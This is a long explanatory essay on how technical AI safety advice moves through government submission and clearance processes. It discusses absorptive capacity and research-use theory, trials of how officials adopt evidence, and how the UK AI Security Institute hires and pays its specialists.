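# Why technical AI safety expertise struggles to enter civil service decision-making

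## How technical advice reaches a government decision

Technical AI safety is the study of how AI models can cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test what models can do, look for gaps in their safeguards and try to explain their behaviour. Most work for AI companies, universities and research organisations outside government. Ministries want their knowledge because frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Career officials seldom have the background to judge claims about these risks alone.

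Since 2023, governments have set up testing units, borrowed specialists, taken in externally funded fellows and appointed expert councils. Some of the resulting advice has changed decisions, but much of it has not. A common explanation is that the civil service, the permanent staff who advise ministers and carry out their decisions, lacks people able to understand the advice. Rival explanations are politics, commercial interest and doubts about the advisers' independence. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how officials and ministers ordinarily make decisions.

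Technical advice is any finding or recommendation that people who build, test or study AI models give to officials or ministers. It isn't binding, and to influence a decision it must reach the decision owner, the official or politician with the authority to make that decision. It mostly reaches them in writing.

### From drafter to decision owner

In the United Kingdom, civil servants ask a minister to make a decision by writing a paper called a submission. According to *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new ministers from the think tank Institute for Government, a submission typically explains why a decision is due, sets out several options with their risks and benefits, and recommends what to do, with the evidence usually in an annex. It then goes through the private office, the small team of civil servants who link the minister with the rest of the department, and into the minister's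 red box of papers.

Advice must be cleared before it reaches the minister. Greenway (2017), a former official, calls this process a "sign-off gauntlet" in *Submissions of authority*. The draft may have to go to the press office, the finance team, scientists, statisticians, economists, the permanent secretary (the department's most senior civil servant) and the special advisers (the minister's own political appointees). The Institute for Government (2024) encourages special advisers to add their own comments before the minister sees the draft. If the proposal affects other departments, their ministers must also agree, either in a cabinet committee or through a "write-round", a letter asking each committee member to accept it.

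American departments work similarly, with different names. At the State Department, an "action officer" consults other interested offices informally, then seeks clearance from only one person in each office, at the lowest appropriate level. The clearing office decides whether to refer the matter further up its own hierarchy. In an older version of these rules, the department warned that too many clearances can leave results "as bad as if no coordination had been attempted". It also let the action officer go ahead without an office that was causing delays, though that only helps if the action officer wants the paper finished.

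In *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*, Vought (2025), writing as director of the president's budget office, reminded the heads of US departments that their legislative proposals and testimony must also go through a central clearance process, which keeps them consistent with the president's policies. An agency expert who concludes that the country needs a new law therefore cannot simply tell Congress so on the agency's behalf.

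A technical finding can enter this process as the reason for writing a paper, as evidence in the draft, as a comment from a scientist at clearance, or in conversation with the minister. A finding that enters late has much less influence, because the options have already been drawn up by the clearance stage. Greenway recalls that colleagues treated a submission as close to a fait accompli. Conversation can bypass the paper altogether when a minister seeks outside advice, as when Iain Duncan Smith, then work and pensions secretary, asked a "red team" of outsiders to review his department's largest welfare reform.

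### An invented finding on its way up

Suppose a government team runs a model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold, on a model that a company will release in three weeks. Testing a model before release is called pre-deployment testing. Sixty volunteers with no relevant training try to plan a serious attack in a harmless simulated form. Fourteen of the 30 who may use the model succeed, compared with 6 of the 30 who have only a search engine. The gap is 27 percentage points, but with so few volunteers the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 50 points. The model probably helps novices, but the effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

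Trouble may start when the test report reaches a policy team, because nobody there was expecting it. Some offices already have a suitable procedure, such as a form, a clearance step or a yearly review, and someone has to put the result into it. Without one, an official must argue for a new submission and work out what the minister would be deciding, such as whether to ask the company to delay, warn the police and the health service, or start on a bill. Much depends on whether the minister has a statutory power (one written in law), because without it a polite request to the company may be the strongest option.

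Someone then has to summarise the result in a sentence. They could fairly describe 14 against 6 as "the model more than doubles novices' chance of success" or as "a very small study found an effect of uncertain size". A drafter who has never worked with confidence intervals may choose between these descriptions based on the tone of the covering email.

At clearance, the economists ask what a delay would cost, the press office wants a line in case the finding leaks, and the department responsible for the technology industry disputes the method. These are all reasonable responses. Greenway saw submissions circulate in a department for months in "comment wars" while the minister did not know the work existed. In the invented example, the model will be released in three weeks. If clearance takes four, the model will already be public and the paper's most useful option will no longer be available.

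A finding that reaches the minister may still lose its detail or be rejected. Greenway writes that no minister reads every word of every annex, and the annex is where the test details are. David Davis, the minister for leaving the European Union from 2016 to 2018, complained to the Institute for Government of receiving a five- or ten-page document with a two-page summary on top, then a one-page summary, then a handwritten note from the private secretary. Summaries that short are unlikely to include the interval from 4 to 50. A minister who does understand the finding may still reject the advice. Sir Patrick McLoughlin, a former cabinet minister, described the job as looking at the experts' options and "taking a political decision on them". Politics also affects advice less visibly, before it reaches the minister. The Institute for Government (2024) tells new ministers that their priorities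 will inevitably influence the advice officials give them. An official who knows that the minister is about to launch a plan for AI growth may soften the draft without being asked.

The same process can still be very quick when a minister wants an answer. Tracey Crouch, a junior minister from 2015 to 2018, remembered a conversation in the morning, a recommendation in the afternoon and a decision by evening.

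### Absorptive capacity

The stalls over wording and summaries are failures of what Cohen and Levinthal (1990) called absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, drawing on psychological research showing that people remember new material by linking it to concepts they already hold. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Learning is therefore hardest in a field that is new to the learner, as frontier AI is to most ministries.

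An organisation's capacity to use outside knowledge is more than the sum of its members' capacities. Cohen and Levinthal describe the "gatekeeper", a specialist who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues. They argue that a few gatekeepers may not be enough, because the people who receive the translation also need some background. In the invented case, even if the testing team is superb, its finding can still get no further than a drafter or private secretary who does not know what to ask. A firm cannot easily buy the missing capacity either, because much of what a newcomer needs is tacit knowledge of the organisation's own routines, which comes only with experience inside it. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing that new technical staff take a long time to become integrated.

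They also describe "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer tell which developments matter, so it sees no reason to resume investing, and meanwhile catching up grows more expensive. A ministry could be locked out in the same way, even if its decisions seemed sensible given what it knew.

Zahra and George (2002), in *Absorptive Capacity*, a later reworking of the idea, broke the ability into four steps. Applied to the invented finding, they look like this:

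- **Acquire**: identify and obtain outside knowledge that matters to the organisation's work. The testing team gets access to the model and runs the test.
- **Assimilate**: analyse and understand it. Officials beyond the testing team grasp what 14 against 6 shows.
- **Transform**: combine it with existing knowledge and adjust routines accordingly. The policy team works the result into its options and its timetable.
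- **Exploit**: use it to extend what the organisation does or to do something new. The minister asks for a delay, or the department makes such tests a standing step before it advises on any release.

Zahra and George use "potential capacity" for the ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, and "realised capacity" for the ability to transform and exploit it. A government can have plenty of potential capacity and almost no realised capacity if, for example, it runs an excellent laboratory whose reports don't affect its decisions.

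Absorptive capacity theory was developed for companies, and some of it changes when applied to a ministry. A firm that ignores useful knowledge may lose money, which signals a problem. *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations* (Butler and Ferlie, 2019) relays the argument that performance targets, with severe penalties for failure, have given British public agencies a substitute for market pressure. *Absorptive Capacity in Practice* (Easterby-Smith, Graca and colleagues) describes this pressure at an English hospital trust whose official rating fell from two stars to zero in 2002. A new chief executive dismissed directors on her second day and recruited people with the right knowledge and contacts, including the official who had been collecting performance data on every trust in the region. Recruitment brought in outside knowledge quickly, but the trust was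 under pressure from a public rating and its chief executive had the authority to replace senior managers. Ministries receive no comparable rating that penalises them for overlooking an evaluation of an AI model.

Butler and Ferlie, who studied an English police force and a local education partnership, distinguish "curbing" routines, which stop an organisation from using outside knowledge, from "enabling" ones. They found that skilled project managers could turn curbing routines into enabling ones, partly because high-level politics restrained them less. This is only partly encouraging for AI safety advice, because the knowledge in their study was a toolset for managing projects and no minister had a stake in it, whereas a decision on whether to hold back a leading company's product is political from the start.

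Easterby-Smith and colleagues studied an internet company that had taken over a rival. They found that managers' ability to appreciate the rival's sales methods depended on their knowledge, while their ability to adopt those methods depended on old debates and internal politics. If absorptive capacity covers both, it can account for any outcome and doesn't help explain what happens to AI advice in particular. It is more useful to limit the term to whether an office could have understood and used the advice, and to treat whether the decision owner wanted to as a matter of politics. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an office that rejected advice had understood it.

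### Four routes for expertise

**Hiring** makes the specialist a civil servant. This route has the best prospect of building lasting capacity, because a permanent employee learns which office approves what and can be present when colleagues write the options. It is also slow, for the reasons Cohen and Levinthal give, and a specialist's technical knowledge becomes outdated after they leave the laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is an example of large-scale hiring.

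A **secondment** is a temporary posting in which a person works for a government body while another organisation still employs them and often pays them. It suits a field where knowledge goes out of date within months, because the person arrives with current experience. But they take that experience with them when the posting ends. If their employer is an AI company, colleagues may also reasonably wonder whose interests the advice serves, so even scrupulous advice can lose its influence.

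A **fellowship** is a fixed-term placement in a government office, and an outside organisation usually chooses and pays the fellow. The host office gets a technically literate worker for little or nothing. Some fellows sit beside the drafter, where they can influence a document more easily than they could from the clearance list. Fellows seldom have the authority to decide, so their influence depends on the superior who reads their notes. The funder's views can also become an issue, just as a secondee's employer can.

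An **advisory council** is a group of outside experts whom a government appoints to give advice that it need not follow. A council can include people who would never take a government job, but it is also the furthest from the drafting, and its report may arrive when the department has no submission under way that could use it. Some laws address this with a duty to reply, which requires the government to answer within a set time and give reasons. A minister can meet that duty by giving good reasons for rejecting the advice.

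### What it means to use advice

In a 1979 article, the American sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished seven meanings of "using" research. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises the article. Three kinds of use matter most for technical advice.

Advisers hope for instrumental use, in which the finding changes a decision. Weiss thought this rare and listed the conditions that must coincide for it to happen. Someone with the authority to decide must face a well-defined decision whose outcome depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, match the circumstances of the choice, arrive while the decision makers are considering it, make sense to them and not run against strong political interests. The invented finding fails at least the clarity condition, and perhaps the timing one. Weiss wrote that when research did have this effect, it was usually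 on "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions".

Conceptual use is slower. Advice changes how officials think about a problem, and may influence a decision years later without anyone noticing the connection. Weiss called this "enlightenment", and Conaway, writing for educators, quotes her view that officials use research less to reach solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". A study of US federal legislators and their staff who worked on childhood obesity between 2000 and 2014 supports her view in at least one field. It found conceptual use in 68% of 6,684 instances, according to an account published by the William T. Grant Foundation.

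In symbolic use, a government cites advice to support a choice it has already made, or points to its advisers to look competent. Weiss noted that agencies sometimes ally themselves with well-known researchers for the prestige. Symbolic use also overlaps with instrumental and conceptual use. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004) surveyed 833 government officials for *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* and found that all three kinds played a significant role at once.

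A fourth outcome is that nobody uses the advice. Weiss believed this was the fate of most studies, which "come and go without leaving any discernible mark". Nelson et al. add, in a 2023 review, that many officials never come across much of the research or do not consider it useful. For AI advice, it matters whether the decision owner read it and rejected it or never saw it, because only the second is good evidence of a fault in how advice reaches officials.

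### Why influence is hard to prove

Nobody can observe what a government would have done without the advice. When many public bodies face the same choice, researchers can compare them, and some have run experiments on when such bodies adopt what the evidence supports. A minister's decision about one model happens only once, so researchers can't study it this way. Easterby-Smith and colleagues had two years of access to the hospital trust and its managers, but they still had difficulty tracing any particular piece of information to a result, because strategy formed as a whole and the chief executive had settled much of it before she arrived.

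Most of the documents that might show how advice reached a decision are unavailable. Submissions to ministers are normally confidential, and there is more reason to withhold a report on a dangerous capability, since it may contain a company's secrets or details that would help an attacker. The remaining evidence is often the testimony of advisers, who have reasons to overstate their influence. British universities had to document their influence on policy for the 2014 assessment of their research, and fellowship programmes have to show results to their funders.

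Boswell (2014), in *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, argues that officials publicise research when its value to them is symbolic and have little reason to mention it when it has changed the substance of a policy. If she is right, we can infer little about an expert panel's influence from whether a minister publicly thanks it. Boswell based her argument on immigration policy in the UK, Germany and the European Commission, and she suspects that the symbolic pattern may be less common in more technical fields. AI policy is technical but now also fairly contentious, so her caution about public credit probably applies.

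Certainty about cause is therefore out of reach in most cases. It is still possible to compare them, by putting the same five questions to each:

1. Who held the expertise, and who employed and paid them?
2. Who owned the decision?
3. Did the advice arrive inside an existing procedure, or did someone have to invent one to receive it?
4. Did anyone have to answer it?
5. What changed?

The last question needs the strictest evidence. A draft that changed after the advice arrived is good evidence, especially if the change matches what the advisers asked for and no one else was asking for it. A speech that quotes the advisers is much weaker evidence.

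## What experiments show about when governments act on evidence

Much of the strongest evidence on how governments use research comes from the small, routine work of local governments. They send out reminders about unpaid bills year after year, so researchers can test different versions, tell officials which worked best and check later what the officials did. A minister may decide only once whether to ask a company to hold back an AI model, so that decision is harder to study this way.

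### Seventy-three trials in American cities

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised controlled trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019. In such a trial, chance decides who gets a new treatment, so the treatment is the most likely cause of any large difference in results. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. Most trials tested a "nudge", a small change to a letter, postcard, email or text message, such as a plainer notice asking drivers to pay overdue traffic fines. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a baseline of about 15%.

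Conditions were unusually good for adoption. The nudges were cheap, the advice was free, and city staff helped design each trial. The legal and communications teams raised any objections before each one began. Afterwards, the behavioural scientists gave each department a short non-technical report and presented the results to city leaders. Starting in March 2021, the researchers contacted every department to find out what it had sent since its trial. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used it again.

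Cities had adopted a nudge after 20 of the 73 trials (27%). But in 45% of the trials, at least one nudge produced a statistically significant improvement, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. The table gives the adoption rates for DellaVigna and colleagues' main comparisons.

| Comparison | Adoption rates |
|---|---|
| Result zero or negative / positive but not significant / positive and significant | 25% / 25% / 30% |
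| Effect size in the bottom / middle / top third | 17% / 28% / 38% |
| Smaller / larger cities | 22% / 32% |
| Cities without / with a certificate for "data-driven" management | 24% / 30% |
| Original city staff all gone / at least one still there | 19% / 33% |
| New communication / one the city already sent | 12% / 67% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The rise from 17% to 38% in the effect-size row would matter a great deal if it were real, but each third contains only about 24 trials, so the researchers couldn't distinguish it from chance. They didn't detect a strong response to evidence, but that doesn't show that cities ignored it.

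The last row compares pre-existing communications, of which cities adopted 14 out of 21, with new ones, of which they adopted 6 out of 52. A communication counts as new if the city had not sent anything like it before the trial. For example, a reminder letter about late utility bills is new if the city had never sent one, and pre-existing if the trial reworded a reminder the city already sent. The new communications that cities dropped include two that had raised the target behaviour by more than 20 points. When the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of behavioural units, to predict the gap in adoption between new and pre-existing communications, the average guess was 11 points. The government workers among them guessed 22. The actual gap was 55 points. It was 60 points (95% confidence interval roughly 30 to 90) after the researchers controlled for the city, the policy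 area, the effect size and several other factors.

Although the trials randomly assigned letters to residents, whether a trial used an existing letter was not random. The 55-point gap is therefore a correlation across 73 cases, and other differences between the two groups of trials might explain it.

### Why the new letters lapsed

The gap was nearly identical for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send, so a city's existing budget for a letter it sends every year probably doesn't explain it.

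Departments that already sent letters may also have been better run, which could explain the gap. Differences between cities can't explain it, because it persists when the researchers compare trials within the same city. The evidence on differences between departments within a city is thinner. The researchers counted the forms that each department had put online and checked how often it updated them. On these measures, the departments in the trials looked much like the same departments in similar cities nearby, which shows that the sample was ordinary. But departments with existing letters may still have been more capable than the others, and they did post somewhat more forms.

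DellaVigna and colleagues think it implausible that officials simply had more faith in the nudges attached to existing letters, because a new letter takes more work to set up and officials would hardly have done that work for an idea they doubted.

Their preferred explanation is organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what it already does. They split adoption into two steps: deciding whether to send anything, and deciding what it should say. For an existing letter, the first step takes no extra effort because the department already has the staff and process to send it, and changing the wording is easy. A new letter has no staff or process behind it once the trial ends. If this is right, cities that didn't adopt a new letter should have sent nothing at all, rather than a letter they liked better, and that is what happened.

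The explanation also implies that evidence should matter more once the first step has been taken. Among the 21 trials that altered an existing letter, DellaVigna and colleagues found that cities adopted the nudge in 9 of the 10 with a statistically significant result (90%) and 5 of the 11 without one (45%). The samples are tiny, and adoption was less strongly related to effect size, but the pattern suggests that officials can respond to evidence when they can apply it to a letter they already send.

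Inertia can have many causes, so the researchers also asked city officials which of seven kinds of help would do most to get a successful nudge adopted. Officials ranked having decision-makers treat it as a priority first, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One wrote that when a manager doesn't expect evaluation, "it falls off their priority list". Officials may be reluctant to admit that they didn't understand a result, so their answers are only weak evidence that misunderstanding wasn't an obstacle. But it probably wasn't one here, since 14 of the 15 city contacts who mentioned the results years later remembered them correctly.

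After 22% of the trials, city staff said they had used similar wording elsewhere or gone on to run their own trials. This looser adoption was more common after significant results and no more common when the letter had already existed. The evidence depends on what staff chose to mention, but this kind of adoption resembles Weiss's conceptual use of research.

### A briefing for Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether telling politicians about research changes what their governments do. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which trains mayors and represents their interests. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending its 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local presenter explained the practice of sending taxpayers reminder letters, showed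 a template and described randomised trials in which such letters had worked. Mayors left with a printed summary.

Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had received invitations phoned the municipalities. About 32% of control-group municipalities were using tax reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21. Tax officials' answers gave almost the same estimate as mayors' answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were exaggerating to please the researchers. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the average gain among all those invited was about 4 points.

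The American and Brazilian results don't conflict, because the two percentages measure different things. The 27% is the share of tested nudges that cities kept, while the 10 points are the increase in the use of reminders that a briefing caused. More than half of the Brazilian municipalities whose mayors attended probably still had no reminders. The obstacles also differed. American officials already knew the results of trials they had helped run, so telling them again would have achieved little. Many Brazilian mayors seem not to have known how well reminders worked, and their beliefs, and those of their tax staff, were more accurate after the session. The mayors could also make the decision themselves, whereas the American researchers dealt mainly with departmental staff who were waiting for someone senior to make the letter a priority.

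Existing procedures may have mattered in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that, among attending mayors whose municipalities already sent a letter, the briefing persuaded about 42% to use the recommended wording. A simpler model that treated all municipalities alike gave a rate of 3.5%. The 42% estimate is imprecise, and the researchers acknowledge that a different model fits the data about as well.

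Hjort and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to other settings, because they chose a policy that is cheap, easy and not obviously sensitive, and a trusted organisation hosted the session. They also cannot rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked just as well.

### Researchers and congressional offices

Legislatures are closer to AI policy than city billing departments are. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* reports what Crowley, Scott and colleagues describe as the first randomised trial of a way to increase the use of research in the US Congress. The trial included 96 offices from the Congress that sat from 2019 to 2021. In the treatment group, trained staff from the Research-to-Policy Collaboration asked each office what it was working on in child and family policy, then brought together researchers with the relevant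 expertise and arranged meetings. Control offices received publicly available research materials.

Over the next six months, about 23% more of the treatment offices than of the control offices introduced a bill that mentioned research evidence. Treatment offices also valued research 7% more as a way of understanding issues, but the two groups did not differ in how much they valued it for deciding policy directly or for defending a position they already held.

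The outcome measure is lenient, since a bill could count if it cited findings or called for more studies. Most bills that members introduce also never become law. The trial is good evidence that regular contact can get research into a draft bill, which is harder than getting it mentioned in a speech. It provides no evidence on whether a contested vote would have gone differently.

Researchers also have to reach an office before it can act on their evidence. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four quick trials in which researchers emailed fact sheets to state legislators and to state and federal staff. The tactics that most often increased engagement were putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by committee.

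### How officials read a result

Other studies measure officials' judgements of evidence rather than their actions, usually by asking them about invented or unfamiliar programmes. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local officials pairs of hypothetical programmes and asked which, if any, they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 details of each programme and its evaluation to estimate how much each affected the officials' choices.

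Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. A favourable political context raised the likelihood of a recommendation by 8.9 points compared with an unfavourable one, and a fit with existing processes raised it by 5.4. The quality of the evidence mattered much less. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group raised the likelihood by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000 raised it by 3.2. Officials were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the effect was shown as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. They rated the same evaluation as better when the programme had a large effect.

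Only 0.7% of the officials whom the researchers emailed took part, and their answers had no real consequences. But an earlier experiment suggests the same thing. Hjort and colleagues let 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, learn the results of real studies of early childhood programmes. The officials were willing to give up part of an experimental budget for the results, and about three-quarters changed their beliefs after seeing them. They gave larger studies more weight, but not as much as they should have under a standard statistical model. A Colombian study was nearly 11 times as large as a Jamaican one, so its results should have received about 11 times as much weight relative to the officials' prior beliefs. The officials gave them less than twice as much.

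Officials making hypothetical choices also underestimated the effect of procedure. They were 5 points more likely to choose a programme described as fitting existing processes, while cities in the real trials were 55 points more likely to keep a nudge if it used a letter they already sent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since "existing processes" in the survey could mean only that a programme needed no extra staff. Still, officials deciding what to recommend probably give little thought to who will run the programme the following year.

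Weak results don't necessarily stop adoption. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) reports a trial with 808 people in Japan, which found that charitable incentives for exercise did not increase walking, while financial incentives added about 1,000 steps a day. In a separate survey, local officials and company employees greatly overestimated the effect of the charitable incentives. Policymakers also cared about outcomes other than steps. An official who keeps a measure that failed its trial may therefore be mistaken about its effect, or may want it for another reason.

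Practical instructions seem to help. *Improving Officials' Use of Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment within Colombia's national planning cycle that gave municipal officials information about programmes to reduce violence against women. Officials became slightly more willing to implement the programmes, by 0.15 on a four-point scale. The shift was larger when the evidence was strong and the information explained how to run the programme. The experiment measured stated intentions, which often lapse, as the American cities showed.

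Briscese and List found in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* that when policymakers learned that a widely used measure didn't work, they revised their opinion of it but also became less keen on running experiments.

### From city letters to frontier AI

Decisions about frontier AI lack almost all the conditions that made these trials possible. A city can reword a reminder for next to nothing, send it to thousands of people and count the payments three months later. A government considering whether to ask a company to delay a model has few precedents, may face objections from the company, and would never observe a harm it prevented. The adoption rates of 27%, 67% and 12% therefore don't show how often ministers will follow technical advice on AI.

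The difference between changing an existing procedure and starting a new one should also hold in national governments, at least in direction. Starting something new there takes much more work than a mailing, because it may require a submission, clearance by several offices and perhaps a law. DellaVigna and colleagues cite some evidence beyond city letters, a 2019 study of 41 innovations funded by the US development agency USAID. Those that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, although they may also have been cheaper. A new finding about AI models and cyberattacks should be easier to use if officials already update a national risk assessment every year. But existing procedures also limit what advice can achieve. For example, a department can use its purchasing rules to avoid buying an unsafe model, but not to stop the company from releasing it.

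Inertia will matter less in a single urgent decision. The new letters lapsed because sending them again the next year was not a settled part of anyone's job. If a company is about to release a dangerous model and the press knows, the question will reach the minister without any procedure, and it will already have the attention from above that city officials asked for. The risk is that the same test won't be run on the next model, when the urgency has passed and someone has to find the staff and money for it.

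How officials read numbers should also carry over, since it doesn't depend on letters. A drafter could describe the result of the invented test, 14 successes in 30 against 6 in 30, as a rise of 27 percentage points or of 133%. The findings of Spohn and colleagues suggest that the second version would win more support, and that the small sample would do little to reduce the finding's credibility. A very small study can alarm officials too much, although advisers usually worry that officials will ignore an alarming result. A test too small to detect a danger may also reassure them when it finds nothing. Scientists in the clearance process may correct both errors if the draft reaches them in time.

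The weak results for city capacity are much less useful for judging whether absorptive capacity affects the use of advice. City population and a management certificate are crude measures of capacity, the task was only to read a short report and change a letter, and the Behavioural Insights Team supplied the expertise for free. A ministry that has to judge whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate needs far more knowledge of its own. A better test would vary capacity directly. Researchers in Ethiopia are attempting this in the trial registered as *Bridging the Gap*, which randomly assigns directorates in trade-related ministries and agencies to ordinary support, training, or training combined with mentoring.

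The experiments can't show how much politics matters either, because most of them excluded it from the start. The American cities tested only nudges that had already passed political and legal checks, and Hjort's team deliberately chose an uncontroversial policy. *Beyond evidence*, an interview study of health policy in Kenya, describes legislators and ministers disregarding evidence that conflicted with their political goals or threatened their reputations. One researcher recalled that there was no time to brief members on a bill because their party wanted it passed at once. China's central ministries adopted 54% of 633 policies nationally after regional experiments, according to work that DellaVigna and colleagues summarise. But the choice of sites and extra effort by local politicians probably biased the results, so a high adoption rate can mean that officials shaped the evidence to support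 what they wanted.

Officials judge the sender of advice as well as its content, even when the policy is uncontroversial. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) arranged for two think tanks and two newspapers of opposing ideologies, and a research institution with no obvious ideology, to send identical advice to local politicians across Spain. It recommended improving the town's Wikipedia page, which earlier research had linked to higher tourist spending. Adoption was 65% higher when the sender's ideology matched the recipient's. If ideology can affect whether politicians improve a Wikipedia page, officials are likely to weigh the source at least as heavily as the finding when advisers are paid by an AI company or by a foundation that campaigns on AI risk.

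## How the UK hired AI specialists into its civil service

The Behavioural Insights Team provided experts to the cities in the American trials at no charge. In 2023, the British government decided to employ its own experts on frontier AI.

The UK's effort to hire AI specialists grew out of a Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". In June 2023 he launched the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The taskforce was small at first. When an MP asked how many AI researchers the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had, ministers answered that there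 were 14, all in the taskforce, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

That November, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced a UK AI Safety Institute, and the taskforce became that institute. By the time of its *Third progress report*, the institute had hired 23 more researchers since October, recruited leaders from DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and begun testing models before release. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers explained in UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* that it would study the most serious risks and leave matters such as bias and freedom of speech to other parts of DSIT, its parent department.

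### The exception to open competition

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, departments must appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. This normally means advertising the post to everyone eligible and judging all applicants against the same criteria. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule, which makes it hard for ministers and officials to give jobs to their friends but also slows hiring.

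The institute's early adverts sent applicants to the ordinary Civil Service Jobs website. In January 2024, for example, WiredGov, a site that republishes government notices, carried such adverts for research scientists and engineers. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached the Commission later that year because the people it wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their field and expected to start work about a week after applying.

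Under section 12 of the Act, the Commission can exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment lets someone take part in a government employment scheme. DSIT argued that the team had an urgent strategic goal and that no one elsewhere in government had the skills it needed. The Commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals", which allow the institute to hire a small number of people without open competition as long as the type of role and the method of selection stay within agreed limits.

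The American trials suggest why this was a clever solution. A one-off exception is like the new letters that cities dropped, because an official has to argue for it from scratch. A Class Approval makes such exceptions part of the office's routine, so it takes much less persuasion to get the next hire approved.

In return, the institute must put candidates through multiple technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly to the Civil Service Commission, which monitors whether it keeps to the conditions. The Commission publishes every exception it approves at the senior management grade of Pay Band 2 and above. The institute's best-paid researchers have a lower base salary than a deputy director, who is a grade below Pay Band 2, so most of them are probably not on the published list. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the Commission's own judgement of whether the conditions are working.

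The Commission was satisfied enough to raise the number of exceptions DSIT may use and to extend the approach to other organisations, which it did not name. It also did not say how many people the institute had hired this way. Because the Commission was describing its own scheme, its favourable verdict is somewhat weaker evidence than an independent assessment would be.

There is also no published evidence that the institute hires in a week. For a post advertised in August 2026, applicants faced a screening interview, a take-home test, a technical interview, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders. The successful candidate also needed a criminal record check and basic security screening before appointment. If each step takes days, the process is quick by government standards but seems unlikely to finish within a week.

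The civil service also still hires AI specialists through open competition. The AI Security Institute's 2025 advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* promised recruitment on merit through fair and open competition and described the job as permanent. Section 12 is an additional route, which the Commission says is meant to give departments highly specialist skills "for a fixed period". Fixed terms suit researchers who see government work as a "tour of duty", as some of them call it, but suit departments less well if, as Cohen and Levinthal argued, newcomers need a long time inside an organisation before their knowledge is much use to it.

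### Base salary and technical allowance

The institute has also had to depart from ordinary pay rules. Its job adverts place technical roles outside the pay framework for the government's digital specialists and split each salary into a base, which is similar to a normal civil service wage, and a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like.

The table compares the 2025 advert with the August 2026 one, AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

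| Level | Total, both years | Base 2025 | Base 2026 | Allowance 2025 | Allowance 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £29,280–£39,280 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £42,505–£52,505 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £49,195–£59,195 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £56,230–£66,230 | £50,395–£60,395 |
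| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £76,230 | £70,395 |

In 2025 the allowance made up 53% of the top package. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the most senior researchers earn more than those a level below only because their allowance is larger. Between the two adverts the base rose by 8% to 12%, but the institute cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds, so total pay stayed the same and only the pension improved. The employer contributes 28.97% of base salary to the pension and nothing on the allowance. At level 7 that contribution is about £21,600 a year in 2026, compared with about £42,000 if it were based on the whole £145,000.

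This is still very generous by civil service standards. In spring 2026 the institute advertised for a deputy director to run its recruitment, finance, security and operations at between £81,000 and £117,800 (AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*). Even at the top of that scale, the person in charge of hiring the researchers could earn £27,200 less than the best-paid of them. A researcher on base salary alone would earn roughly half the advertised package, which suggests what a department without the allowance could offer for the same skills.

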